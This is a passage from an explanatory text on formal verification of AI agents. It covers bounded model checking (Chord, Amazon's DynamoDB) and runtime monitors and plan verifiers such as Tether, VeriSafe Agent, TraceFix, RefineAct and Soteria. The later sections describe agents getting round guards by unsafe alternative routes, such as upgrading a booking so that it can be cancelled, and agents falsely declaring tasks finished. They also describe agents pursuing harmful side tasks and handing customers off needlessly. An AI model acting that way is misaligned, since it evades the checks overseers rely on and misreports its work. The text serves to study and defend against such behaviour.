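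In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*, Marinov, Andoni and colleagues measured how small a limit on input size can be and still expose faults in ordinary program code. They took correct implementations of standard data structures and made faulty copies by making small changes to the code. Their tool then generated every valid input up to a given size, or scope, and ran the faulty copies on all of them. For a search tree, which stores items in order in a branching structure, there are 1,769,472 ways to fill in the fields at scope 3. Only 15 of these are valid and distinct trees, so testing all 15 takes little computing time.

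Inputs up to scope 5 were enough to execute every statement in the search tree's code, but catching every fault took scope 6. A bound can therefore be large enough to exercise every part of a model and still be too small to expose its faults. The whole experiment took less than 15 seconds, and exhaustive tests at a small size often did better than random tests at somewhat larger ones. However, the faults were small slips in textbook code, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems like the calendar's, which came from rules that interact across several actions.

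Recent practice follows the same pattern. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes an Alloy model of a safety analysis in WGSL, a language for programming graphics chips. The analysis rejects programs in which some threads might wait at a barrier that others never reach. The researchers found problems in the official specification, and all their proposed changes were accepted. After fixing the problems, they raised the search bound well past the size at which the last problem had appeared and found no more. They treat this not as a proof but as a more systematic version of the confidence that comes from testing.

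### Chord: few computers, many events

Chord is a protocol that arranges computers in a ring without central control. Each computer has a numerical identifier, a pointer to the next computer in the ring (its successor), and spare pointers in case the successor fails. Computers can join or leave at any time, and the protocol is supposed to repair the ring afterwards. The 2001 paper that introduced Chord advertised "provable correctness" and was for several years the fourth most cited paper in computer science. In *Using Lightweight Modeling To Understand Chord*, Zave modeled the protocol in about 100 lines of Alloy and showed that the published version is incorrect. None of the seven properties that Chord's designers listed as invariants holds.

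One of her counterexamples splits the ring in two. It starts with two members, 25 and 60. Each has one spare pointer to the member two places ahead, which in a ring of two is itself. Two new members join, one in each gap, and become the old members' successors. Both new members then fail before the old members have refreshed their spare pointers. Each old member falls back on its spare, which still points to itself. The network is now two separate rings of one member each, and the protocol cannot reunite them.

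Four computers are enough to produce this fault, as the small scope hypothesis predicts, but the trace is long. A newcomer needs one event to join and four more to become fully part of the ring, so the two arrivals, two failures and two fallbacks take 14 events. According to Zave, a typical counterexample took 20 events, while the Analyzer could search only traces of fewer than five, so automatic search alone would have missed them all. She found the traces by working backwards from a broken ring to a legitimate start, then used the Analyzer to confirm each finished trace, which requires no search.

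Zave, in slides also titled *How to Make Chord Correct*, recorded the network sizes at which new counterexamples appeared when each member kept two successors:

| Version of Chord | Many new counterexamples | Just one new counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3 and 4 nodes | 5 nodes |
| Nearly correct | 4 and 5 nodes | 6 nodes |

She found no counterexamples to the corrected version with up to nine nodes and three successors. Spin follows traces of any length, but it could completely analyse networks of only four or five nodes, so anyone relying on it would have missed the fault that required six. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (Zave, 2016) reports many new counterexamples at six nodes and the slides report one, but both agree that no new ones appeared in larger networks.

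Some networking researchers dismissed the flaws as too obvious for any implementer to leave unfixed, or too improbable to matter. Zave replied that some published implementations still contained them, and that nobody can estimate their probabilities without knowing the timing of each implementation. The argument that such flaws are improbable is even weaker for an AI agent, because an attacker who writes the web pages or emails the agent reads can deliberately try to cause an unlikely sequence of events.

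### Thirty-five steps at Amazon

Zave's results helped persuade Amazon's engineers to try formal methods. They first evaluated Alloy, but chose TLA+ because they could find no practical way to represent their richer data structures in Alloy (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*).

Rath had designed the part of Amazon's DynamoDB database that copies customers' data between data centres and recovers from failures. He had already tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and stress-tested it on real hardware. He had also written detailed informal proofs, which exposed several early mistakes. He then wrote a 939-line TLA+ specification and checked it with TLC on a cluster of ten eight-core machines. TLC found a sequence of failures and recovery steps that could lose data, and the shortest trace had 35 high-level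 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had not found the fault.

If a system offers just three choices at every step, there are 3³⁵, or about 5 × 10¹⁶, sequences of 35 steps. TLC could reach the fault because different sequences often lead to the same state, and it explores each state only once. A search that stopped after 34 steps would have missed it. Amazon's engineers had often observed combinations of events in practice that were at least as complicated as the one that caused this fault.

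A model is equally useful for testing a fix. Another Amazon engineer modelled an algorithm with a known fault that had surfaced only after months of testing, and TLC found it in seconds. He then added the fix that the team had already designed and reviewed, and TLC showed that the same problem could still occur by a different route. But TLC checks only the properties people specify. In a third project, nobody had used it to check liveness, so it missed a fault that stopped the system from making progress, and a larger bound would not have helped.

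### A leak that takes four steps

Permissions can create long traces in the same way, since the user may grant one early and the agent may rely on it much later. Suppose the calendar agent may email an event's title to Bob once the user has confirmed that he may see it. The following illustrative model, which is not the one Doshi and colleagues built, covers one event and one recipient. It has four yes-or-no variables: *made* (the event exists), *ok* (the user has confirmed), *private* (the title reveals something private) and *leaked*. All four start false, and an action leaves unchanged any variable that its row does not mention.

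| Action | Allowed if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Create the event with a harmless title | ¬made | made′ |
| User confirms that Bob may see the title | made ∧ ¬private | ok′ |
| Change the title to something private | made | private′ |
| Email the title to Bob | ok | leaked′ = (leaked ∨ private) |

The invariant is ¬leaked. The second row assumes that the user would refuse to disclose a private title.

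Suppose the agent creates an event called "Appointment", and the user confirms that Bob may see this title. The user then asks the agent to rename the event "STD treatment". If the agent emails the new title to Bob, relying on the old confirmation, Bob learns about the treatment even though every action satisfied its precondition.

No run shorter than four steps produces a leak. The email must go out while *ok* and *private* are both true, the user confirms only while the title is harmless, and the event must exist before it can be confirmed or renamed. A check of all runs up to three steps therefore passes, with no sign that a check up to four steps would fail. TLC, with no step limit, would find the leak after visiting six states.

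Doshi and colleagues write that Alloy confirms "safety violations cannot occur with the given tools" once their policies are in force. They say that the Analyzer explored bounded traces, but they give neither the scope nor the length of the traces. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that no violation occurs in runs up to whatever bound they used. Their model may be free of the outdated-confirmation fault, but readers cannot tell whether the traces were long enough to reveal it.

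The repair is to make every change of title withdraw the confirmation, so that the third action also sets *ok* to false.

### When a bounded result becomes general

The repaired model has only four reachable states: nothing exists, the event exists, the event exists with a confirmed title, and the event exists with a private title that the user has not confirmed. Every permitted action either moves the model between these states or leaves its state unchanged. Once TLC has visited all four, its result holds for runs of any length, though only for one event and one recipient. This approach takes computing time and memory, which is why Rath needed a cluster.

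**Induction** avoids the need to enumerate whole runs. An inductive invariant is a condition I that satisfies three requirements:

1. I holds in every initial state.
2. If I holds in a state, it also holds after any permitted action.
3. Whenever I holds, so does the property we care about.

None of these requirements involves more than two consecutive states, so Alloy can check them without long traces. Zave could therefore verify networks of nine nodes even though the tool could search only fewer than five events.

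In the repaired calendar model, ¬leaked fails the second requirement. Consider a state in which *ok* and *private* are both true and nothing has leaked. Emailing Bob from there causes a leak. No run ever reaches that state, but ¬leaked does not exclude it. The stronger condition

I = ¬leaked ∧ ¬(ok ∧ private)

does. Creating the event affects neither *ok* nor *private*. The user confirms only when *private* is false, and changing the title makes *ok* false. An email requires *ok*, so by I the title is harmless and nothing leaks. I is therefore inductive.

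Finding such a condition took a few minutes here but years for Chord. When an event broke Zave's trial invariant, she had to decide whether to strengthen it, because the state before the event could never occur, or weaken it, because the state after the event was harmless. Sometimes these changes led her back to where she had started. *How to Make Chord Correct* (Zave, 2015) gave a proof only by assuming that a few members never leave. *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces*, a year later, dropped that assumption. If each member stores r successors, the final invariant requires that every member has at least one live successor and that there are at least r + 1 nodes that no member's successor list skips over. *It Takes a Village* (2025), an article on specifying protocols, points out that the properties Chord's designers had claimed do not resemble this invariant.

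Induction in Alloy covers runs of any length, but only networks up to a certain size. A **cutoff theorem** removes the size limit by showing that, for a certain class of systems and properties, any fault that can occur at some size also occurs at or below a fixed small size. Zave cites Emerson and Namjoshi's proof that rings of four nodes are enough to exhibit every violation of a property about neighbouring pairs. She adds that it does not directly apply to Chord, whose important properties concern the entire ring. Each new class needs its own proof, and a modest change to a system can put it outside the class that the proof covers.

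For the illustrative calendar, a simple cutoff argument shows that checking one event and one recipient is enough to find a leak of one title to one person. Suppose such a leak occurs in a run with two hundred events. If we delete every step that concerns other events or other people's confirmations, the leak is still there, and the remaining steps are still permitted because their preconditions mention only this event and this person. The argument fails if an email can combine details from two events, or if a rule like the earlier *owed* variable makes one event wait for another.

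A general proof covers every size and length. Zave eventually wrote an informal one for Chord but kept the Alloy check beside it, since the proof explains why the protocol works and the check guards against human error in the proof. The earlier exploration also saved her from trying to prove false statements. In her slides, she said she hadn't done a "real" proof for any size because she did not know how, though she was trying.

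The bound also doesn't matter when the check covers only one concrete example. As *Modal Object Diagrams* explains, the example determines how many objects the check needs, so the answer is complete. Checking whether a model permits one recorded run is therefore much easier than checking whether it permits any bad run.

### Passes that come from contradictory constraints

If the facts in an Alloy model contradict one another, no situation satisfies them all, so the Analyzer has none to examine and every check passes. A check that the agent never sends an email would pass, and so would a check that it always sends one.

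A total contradiction is fairly easy to notice, but constraints that exclude only some runs are harder to spot. The literal notification rule, for example, excluded every meeting with two attendees. *Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (2026), which includes a study of students' Alloy exercises, calls a predicate overconstrained when it excludes situations that the reference answer allows. For a new agent, there is no reference answer to compare with.

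The bound can cause the same trouble. If a `fact` requires every event to have at least three attendees, then no event can exist at a scope of two people, and every check about events passes. The library that orders the calendar's steps can also hide violations, because it requires every run to have exactly the stated number of steps. Suppose a modeller adds a rule under which the agent leaks a secret at its second step and then has no permitted action left. No five-step run can begin that way, so a check at scope 5 misses the leak. Modellers usually fix this by adding a "do nothing" step that is always allowed, so that a short run can continue to the full length.

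A real example is a fault in Chord that Zave reported in 2015 and that was absent from her 2012 results. Chord starts with a single member, say 48. When 62 and 37 join, 48 is the only member they can point to, so it fills both places in each new member's list of successors. If 48 then fails, the remaining two cannot find each other. This needs only three nodes, but her 2012 model included a constraint that no member fails if its failure would leave another without a live successor. Chord's designers had made the same assumption, which is reasonable as long as the spare pointers lead to different computers. The constraint rules out the failure of 48, so no search of that model, however large, could have produced the trace.

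A few cheap tests expose most of these problems:

- **Ask for any example at all.** In Alloy, `run {}` does this. If it finds nothing, the facts are contradictory or the scope is too small for them.
- **Ask for an example of each action.** Zave did this for every type of event in Chord, because she had written the events as logical constraints that might have been impossible to satisfy. The `useful` predicate did the same for a whole task.
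- **Check something false.** The command `check { no SendEmail }` ought to fail. If it passes, the agent in the model can never send an email.
- **Break the model on purpose.** Remove the confirmation rule and the leak should return. This also exposes a property that is true of every possible model, a mistake that language models sometimes make when they write properties themselves.

If no state satisfies the initial condition of a TLA+ model, TLC has no states to explore and therefore finds no violation. The number of states is thus the first thing to check in its output. TLC can also list how often each action occurred, and any count of zero should be explained.

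### Choosing and reporting a bound

Choosing a bound such as `for 5` involves two decisions, how many objects to allow and how many steps. For objects, a good starting point is the smallest number that could violate the property, plus a few more so that the rules can interact. A calendar leak needs one event and one person who does not attend it. Adding a second event and an attendee allows for a rescheduled meeting, so three events and three people are a reasonable bound.

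To choose a step limit, the modeller can trace how one action makes another possible. The illustrative leak used each of the model's four actions once, so a limit below the number of actions is suspect. That number is only a minimum, since Chord has seven kinds of event and splitting its ring took 14 events.

Alloy lets the user set the two limits separately:

`check { not private_leak } for 3 but 8 Step`

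This gives the five relations 105 variables in total, compared with 125 at `for 5`, and covers longer runs. Fewer variables do not guarantee a faster search, but agents' faults often depend on the order of actions, so it is usually better to check agents with fewer objects and more steps.

The modeller then increases the bound until new faults stop appearing, and continues past that point. Jovanovic and Sullivan (2021), in *REACH*, observe that Alloy users commonly examine small examples first and move on to larger ones as their confidence grows. The Analyzer shows examples in whatever order the solver finds them, so Jovanovic and Sullivan built an extension that presents them roughly by size. Zave found her last new fault at six nodes and searched up to nine. She also argued that larger networks should be safe, because Chord's remaining faults arise when a member's list of successors wraps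 all the way round the ring. This becomes harder as the ring grows, and her search included rings three times as long as the list. Such an argument is more useful than increasing the bound again. Without one, the modeller can insert known faults, as Marinov and colleagues did, and see how large the search must be to catch them all.

An overseer should receive more than the word "verified". For the calendar, a useful report might read:

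With up to three people and three events, the Analyzer found no leak in runs of eight steps. The last fault we found needed four steps. The agent can still move a meeting and tell Bob. The check fails if we remove the confirmation rule. We assume the user never agrees to disclose a private title.

A report on a TLC run should also give the number of states, whether the search finished or ran out of time or memory, and any artificial limits, such as a cap on the length of a message queue. An overseer can then compare the check with what the agent actually does. On the agent's fortieth tool call, the gate still enforces every precondition, but an eight-step check provides no direct evidence that those preconditions are enough to prevent a leak in a run that long. If the agent routinely runs that long, the designers need an inductive invariant or a complete search of the reachable states.

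## Tying each action to the model

A checked model can restrain an agent only if software compares the agent's tool calls with it. Suppose the calendar agent calls `update_event` with an event number and a new start time. The domain model has an action, `UpdateEvent`, whose precondition depends on who still needs to be emailed, but it has no event numbers or start times. The gate has to identify which model action the call corresponds to and look up the variables in that action's precondition before it allows or refuses the call.

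If the gate matches a call to the wrong model action, or its record of the current state is wrong, it applies a sound rule to the wrong situation. For example, many calendar programs can email attendees automatically when an event changes. If the gate treats a call that changes an event only as an update, the email is sent without being checked.

Developers can bring the model in at several points, and their choice determines what an overseer has to trust.

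| Design | How a real call becomes a model action | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's prompt contains the model. | The agent makes the connection itself. | The agent |
| A gate tests each call separately. | Software reads the tool's name and arguments. | The mapping, and the absence of any route around the gate |
| A monitor also keeps track of state. | Software combines the call with a record of earlier ones. | All of the above except the agent, plus the record |
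| A verifier tests the whole plan first. | The agent writes the plan in the model's own actions. | The descriptions of what each tool does, and the agent's adherence to the plan |

Most working systems combine two or more of these.

### Reading a command or watching it run

A call such as `send_email(to, text)` is easy to map to the model because its name and arguments show most of what it does. Coding agents often work through a terminal instead, where a short command can start a script that reads, deletes or uploads anything.

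Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how well a gate can detect invalid commands from their text. The test set held 9,930 commands for 482 programs, and a fifth of the commands were valid. A simple checker tested whether the syntax was legal, whether the program existed and whether it accepted the options given. It caught 95.8 per cent of the invalid commands and wrongly refused 10.0 per cent of the valid ones, and it usually took under three milliseconds per command. Every wrong refusal came from the option check, which relied on incomplete help texts. Letting one ambiguous kind of option through reduced wrong refusals to 7.0 per cent. The checker missed no additional errors as a result, but the test set contained no errors of that kind. The checker does not assess whether a valid command would do harm, such as deleting the wrong directory.

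Althoubi also found that the form of an edit to source code affects what a gate can catch. When edits specified the lines to replace by number and the file had shifted by one line since the agent read it, 99.1 per cent of them corrupted the file without any error message. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced either matched it or failed visibly. For the same reason, `update_event` would be safer if it took the meeting's current start time as well as the new one. The gate could then detect that somebody had moved the meeting in the meantime and refuse the update.

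*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command to observe its effects, rather than predicting them from the command's text. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the file system, so its changes do not reach the real files, and its network requests go through a proxy that can hold them back. The system records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact a server. From these it infers a sequence of abstract actions, such as *read*, *copy* and *uploadNet*, and checks them against the policy. It then either commits the changes or discards them.

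System calls do not show how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the contents of the first reached the second. This causes some unnecessary refusals but avoids missing a flow between files it tracks. Tether requires trust in many components, none of which is a language model. They include the operating system's kernel, the tracing layer, the disposable file layer, the network proxy, the inference of abstract actions, and the software of Lean, the proof language in which the policies are written.

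### Why the gate needs a memory

Sistla and colleagues give an example in which the same command is harmless the first time and harmful the second. An agent may upload a status report to an outside site but must not upload the company's inventory. It uploads `report.txt`, copies the inventory over `report.txt`, and runs the same upload command again. A gate that checks each command in isolation has to treat both uploads alike.

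Tether gives every file a label, σ(file), and updates it after each action. In simplified form:

- After *copy(a, b)*, σ(b) = σ(a).
- The gate allows *upload(a)* only if σ(a) is Public.

The copy makes the report's label Sensitive, so the second upload fails. The same two rules still work even if the agent first passes the inventory through ten temporary files.

Rules that depend on earlier actions are common. *FAVA* (2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents in public software projects. In 90 per cent of the projects analysed, it found rules about the order of steps, such as not committing code before running the tests. Spending limits can also depend on earlier actions. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a rule without memory can cap one transfer at 10 credits but cannot take earlier transfers into account. Even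 when the gate keeps a record, two agents that share a budget may each check that 10 credits remain and then each spend 10. To prevent this, the gate has to check and update its record as one indivisible step.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two collections of coding tasks in which some agents also pursued a harmful side task. It stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3 per cent of the harmless runs in one collection and 5.0 per cent in the other. That scope excludes runs that touch state the system cannot trace, such as the contents of a database, though Tether can detect and block these at the boundary. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, so Tether would not stop an agent that deliberately put a false figure in the status report.

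### Taps on a phone

A phone agent outputs taps and swipes, and it is impossible to tell what a tap at given screen coordinates will do without knowing which button is there. In *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (2025), Lee, Lee and colleagues ask each app's developers to link buttons to the changes they cause. For their system, VeriSafe Agent, developers write five to ten lines of code for each kind of state and wrap the existing code behind the relevant buttons. When the agent taps a button, the wrapper first reports the change the tap would cause, such as setting the restaurant's name to "S". The button's own code runs only if the check succeeds.

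The rules come from the user's request. For "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", GPT-4o writes a formula like this one:

restaurant = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ available → Reserve

Software checks the formula's syntax and types. A second language model then translates it back into English, and a third compares the result with the original request. After that, no language model judges the taps, but the gate still uses a neural network to match strings such as "Jan 01" and "January 1st". The network converts each string into a numerical representation, and the gate accepts the two as a match if their similarity is above 0.7.

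A condition can be false without the agent having made a mistake. An agent buying three apples may have to add them one at a time, so a condition requiring three apples in the basket is false until the last one is added. VeriSafe Agent therefore only warns about a false condition, and lets the action through if the agent repeats it. Before a critical action, such as making the reservation, it requires every condition to be true. But it relies on the agent to flag its own action as critical, so an agent that left out the flag, through an error or because of a malicious message on the screen, would get only a warning. The developers who wrap the buttons could mark the critical ones instead.

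Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 apps. In half of the cases the recorded actions matched the instruction, and in the other half the researchers had altered the instruction so that the actions no longer matched. The comparison systems used GPT-4o to review every action, either before or after it happened. On the 50 cases with long instructions, which needed 19 steps on average, the system that checked beforehand was right 68 per cent of the time, the one that checked afterwards 76 per cent, and VeriSafe Agent 88 per cent. With a stored list of the conditions relevant to each instruction, VeriSafe Agent reached 94 per cent.

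The headline false refusal rate of 2.7 per cent is for the version with the stored list. The published precision and recall imply that without the list, the gate wrongly flagged 12 of the 150 correct runs, or 8 per cent, including 5 of the 25 long ones. The researchers also had no access to the commercial apps' source code, so they annotated the screens by hand. Their results therefore show how the rules perform with a careful mapping, which app developers might not provide.

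The phone agent still completed more tasks with VeriSafe Agent's help. It finished 10 of the 25 long tasks unaided and 19 after retrying with VeriSafe Agent's feedback, or 23 with the stored list. Feedback from the GPT-4o reviewers led to no additional completions. Some of VeriSafe Agent's gain has little to do with refusing actions, because it also gives the agent a running list of the conditions met and remaining. VeriSafe Agent's extra cost hardly grows with the length of the task, since the language models write the rules once. Reviewing every action with GPT-4o roughly doubles the cost of running the agent.

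### TraceFix: a verified protocol in the prompt

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a full model check with a gate that enforces only part of the model, and measures what each contributes. It studies coordination between agents that share files and equipment and send each other messages. Such a group can deadlock, when each agent waits for another and none can continue, or livelock, when the agents stay busy without making progress.

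A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, designs the protocol from a description of the task. It first lists the agents, the locks and the message channels, with the kinds of message each channel may carry. An agent must hold a lock to use the resource it protects, and only one agent can hold each lock at a time. Claude then writes each agent's procedure in PlusCal, a notation that looks like ordinary program code and translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent may choose, for instance between approving a draft and asking for changes, the procedure uses "either … or", and TLC explores both branches in combination with everything the other agents might be doing.

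TLC checks for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and locks still held or messages still unread at the end. If it finds a violation, the language model receives the counterexample, edits the PlusCal and tries again. TLC does not check for livelock, because Xia and colleagues want to allow loops such as a reviewer repeatedly rejecting a draft.

One task involved seven agents writing a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The data analyst served each researcher once and then stopped. When a reviewer sent one researcher's section back for revision, the researcher asked the analyst for new figures, but the analyst had already stopped and could not answer. The reviewer was then stuck waiting for the researcher, and the editor was stuck waiting for the reviewer. The language model changed the analyst's procedure so that it stayed until every researcher had finished, and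 then fixed a similar fault in the reviewer's. TLC searched the revised model's 7.7 million states and found no other violation.

Of the 48 tasks, 30 (62.5 per cent) passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after at most four repairs. Of the 16 easy tasks, 14 passed at the first attempt, compared with only 4 of the 16 hard ones. No final check took more than a minute. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. Another five were made because TLC ran out of time. These five deserve suspicion because the language model resolved the timeouts by lowering the limit on queued messages or simplifying how agents retry, which can remove behaviour that the real task needs. Xia and colleagues found that verification brought less consistent benefits on such tasks.

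The agents then ran under four arrangements. In the first two rows of the table, each agent's prompt contained its procedure. The monitor in the first row refused any message or lock request not on the protocol's list. The mediator handled all locks and messages for the agents. The figures are for GPT-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row.

| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
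|---|---|---|
| Procedure in the prompt, with monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Procedure in the prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Shared chat room, no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

Putting the model in the prompt evidently helps, and enforcing it with a gate helps more. Over its 432 runs, the monitor refused 1,354 requests, about three per run. The full comparison of 3,456 runs included a repeat of every test with the weaker GPT-5-nano. With that model, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points under the monitor and the mediator, but by 30 to 36 points under the other two arrangements. Xia and colleagues attribute this resilience to the verified protocol. But the agents with only a prompt had instructions derived from the same protocol, so much of the resilience must come from enforcement.

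A separate experiment measured the value of the model check by keeping the monitor and comparing, on 15 tasks, a protocol that had passed TLC with one that had failed. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 31.1 per cent of runs with the failed protocol and 14.1 per cent with the passed one, which works out at 42 and 19 of 135 runs. Average completion rose from 72.6 per cent with the failed protocol to 82.1 per cent with the passed one. The difference was largest when the researchers injected faults, as one would expect, because a model checker explores rare orders of events that ordinary runs do not.

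Verified protocols still deadlocked because TLC had checked the agents' procedures step by step, but the monitor enforced only the list of locks, channels and message types. Suppose the procedure requires a developer agent to release the code repository before it asks for the build server, but the agent asks without releasing it. The monitor allows the request because the agent is allowed to use both locks. If a testing agent already holds the build server and is waiting for the repository, neither agent can continue.

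The monitor accepts any number of permitted requests in any order, or E\*, where E is the set of permitted requests. TLC verified a much smaller set of sequences. To accept only those, the monitor would have to record each agent's position in its procedure and refuse requests that do not belong there. Xia and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The mediator's results suggest it could be risky, because agents under the mediator had no way to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, and they often finished most of a task but not all of it.

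### What refusal can enforce

A gate that can only refuse calls can enforce "never" (a safety property) but not "must eventually" (liveness), as the calendar's notification rule showed. Fred Schneider, who later worked with Lamport on hyperproperties, made this limit exact in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that watch a program and stop it when its next step would break the policy. Such a monitor knows the steps so far and nothing about the future. It can therefore enforce a policy P only if every run that breaks P does so at some definite point, after which no continuation could put things right:

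r ∉ P ⇒ there is a finite beginning b of r such that every run that begins with b is outside P

This is the definition of a safety property. Adding a deadline, such as "Bob hears about the new time within ten steps", turns the notification rule into one, but it doesn't help Bob much, because the gate can stop the agent at the tenth step and he still won't have an email.

Doshi and colleagues propose four responses to an action: block it, require something, allow it, or ask the user. The monitor needs only past events to decide whether to block or allow an action. The same is true of asking, once the monitor records the user's answer, because the rule becomes "never disclose this without a confirmation". The software can enforce that rule perfectly, but it can't ensure that the user reads the question.

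"Require" can mean a precondition, such as a confirmation before an email, or a future obligation, such as a notification after an update. A gate can enforce the precondition but not the obligation. The developers' best option is often to have the tool meet the obligation instead of the agent. For example, `update_event` itself can send every attendee a standard message with the new time, so the agent doesn't have to remember to notify them. The domain model must then treat the update and the messages as one action, and the privacy rule must permit the standard message.

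Batole, Khomh and Rajan (2026), in *RefineAct*, offer some evidence of how often each response arises. In their system, a language model turns the user's request into a goal and a series of steps with preconditions, written in the logic language Prolog. A Prolog program then gives one of four verdicts on each action. Over 144 tasks with emulated tools, agents proposed 1,081 actions:

| Verdict | Nearest response in Doshi and colleagues' scheme | Share of actions |
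|---|---|---|
| Approve | Allow | 50.7% |
| Approve after confirmation | Ask | 21.4% |
| Revise, usually because an earlier step is missing | Require | 27.0% |
| Reject | Block | 0.9% |

Outright blocking was rare, and most interventions concerned a missing step or the need for permission. Users would soon tire of being asked about one action in five, and people tend to stop reading questions they are tired of. An experiment with emulated tools cannot measure this effect.

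RefineAct also illustrates Schneider's limit in practice. When an agent tries to declare a task finished too early, RefineAct refuses the declaration and names a tool to call. After a revision request, agents produced an acceptable action within three attempts in 68 per cent of cases. In most of the failures, the agent kept declaring the task finished instead of doing the remaining work. The gate could keep refusing indefinitely, but it could not do the work itself. RefineAct has a more serious weakness with other kinds of action. After three failed attempts, the agent may go ahead with its last proposal anyway, so the gate does not guarantee that a rejected action never runs either.

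RefineAct cut the share of tasks with a safety failure from 77 to 39 per cent and raised the average helpfulness score from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. It added 20 seconds to a task that had taken 34. However, o1, a stronger model, wrote the steps that guided a GPT-4o-mini agent, so some of the improvement may come from better planning rather than from the checks.

### Soteria: checking the plan first

A verifier can reject a plan that leaves something unfinished, although a gate cannot make an agent finish. Soteria, the system in which Dafny checks an airline agent's plan, does this before the first tool call. The plan is a graph whose nodes are stages of the task and whose edges are tool calls with conditions, such as "if the customer booked within the past 24 hours". A plan may not contain loops, so every path ends.

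For the proof, He and colleagues add an imaginary log to the plan that records the step number, arguments and result of every relevant call. At the end of each path, Dafny must prove that the log obeys the rules. For cancellations, one rule reads

∀ cancellation i, ∃ flown check j: step(j) < step(i) ∧ booking(j) = booking(i) ∧ result(j) = "not flown"

Because the test comes at the end of the path, a rule can also require one call to follow another. In one benchmark, agents must read a file back after writing it, and Dafny can reject any plan in which some path skips the read.

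The agent may still depart from its plan, and Soteria offers two ways to handle this. In strict mode, it permits only the calls that the plan allows next. If a customer wants to cancel one reservation and see the details of another, strict mode blocks the harmless lookup unless the plan includes it. In the default mode, the plan is only guidance, and a monitor checks each call against the rules and the record of earlier calls. The monitor enforces "never" rules before each call and checks for unmet obligations at the end of the task. It can then report that the agent never read the file back, but this mode loses the guarantee that a verified plan provided.

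An overseer has to trust the rules, the monitor and the tool descriptions. If the description of the check for flown bookings is wrong, a plan can pass Dafny and still cancel one. The software also has to track the source of data, since another rule requires a refund amount to come from the reservation the agent looked up.

He and colleagues compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other guards. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts test calls against written rules. The table gives safe success rates (the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule) and costs for 50 airline tasks.

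| Model | Safe success, unguarded | Safe success, best alternative | Safe success, Soteria | Cost per task, unguarded | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 50% | 60% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28% | 36% | 62% | $0.02 | $0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 30% | 70% | $0.08 | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% | 56% | 88% | $0.32 | $0.80 |

The monitor's checks take negligible time. Most of the extra cost comes from planning, because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer speaks.

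It is less clear than the table suggests how much of the gain comes from proving the plan correct. He et al. added the components one at a time. For GPT-5.4-mini, safe success was 44 per cent with an unverified plan, and rose to 46 with verification, 50 with reusable sub-plans, and 60 with the monitor. For Gemini, verification made no difference, and the monitor raised safe success from 38 to 62 per cent. When they repeated the GPT-5.4-mini experiment five times with fewer planning attempts, Soteria averaged 50.8 per cent and AgentSpec 48.0, with overlapping margins of error.

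The largest improvement, Opus's rise from 46.5 to 90.4 per cent on retail tasks, had a different cause. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then handed the customer to a human agent instead of making the exchange. The plan specified the action to take. This reduced hesitation more than it prevented dangerous actions.

### Safety gained and tasks lost

Blocking unsafe actions does not necessarily mean that agents complete their tasks safely. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a guard blocked 94 per cent of customer-service agents' unsafe actions. In most settings, fewer than 5 per cent of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. They call this loss the "verifier tax". The finding comes from a single study, which they note nobody has replicated.

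An airline run that He and colleagues describe is an example of another route. The rules allowed cancellation for business-class bookings, and an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class and then cancelled it. Soteria's monitor would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had skipped the flown check. But the formal cancellation rule accepts any booking that a lookup shows to be in business class, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the booking, looking it up again and running the flown check.

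VeriSafe Agent, RefineAct and Soteria all report more completed tasks and fewer violations, at least on some benchmarks, which seems to contradict the verifier tax. All three tell the agent what is missing and what to do next, whereas a bare refusal leaves it to guess. The studies use different tasks, models and rules, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the reason returned with a refusal affects the outcome as much as the refusal itself.

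Checking actions again reduces the number of tasks completed when tasks take many steps. On 43 tasks with files and documents, unguarded Opus completed 13, but only 5 without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 8, all within the rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the rules protect. Some forbid serious harm, such as deleting data files. Others require the agent to list a folder before writing to it, and skipping that step does little damage if the agent still produces the right file. Completing five fewer tasks would be a small drawback if the rules prevented the loss of a customer's records, but a large one if they only enforced tidy habits.

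The two studies measure safety differently, so Soteria's zero violations and RefineAct's remaining 39 per cent do not show that Soteria is safer. He and colleagues counted violations of the rules that their monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. Batole and colleagues had a separate evaluator judge whether each run was safe, so RefineAct's figure includes harm that its rules did not cover.

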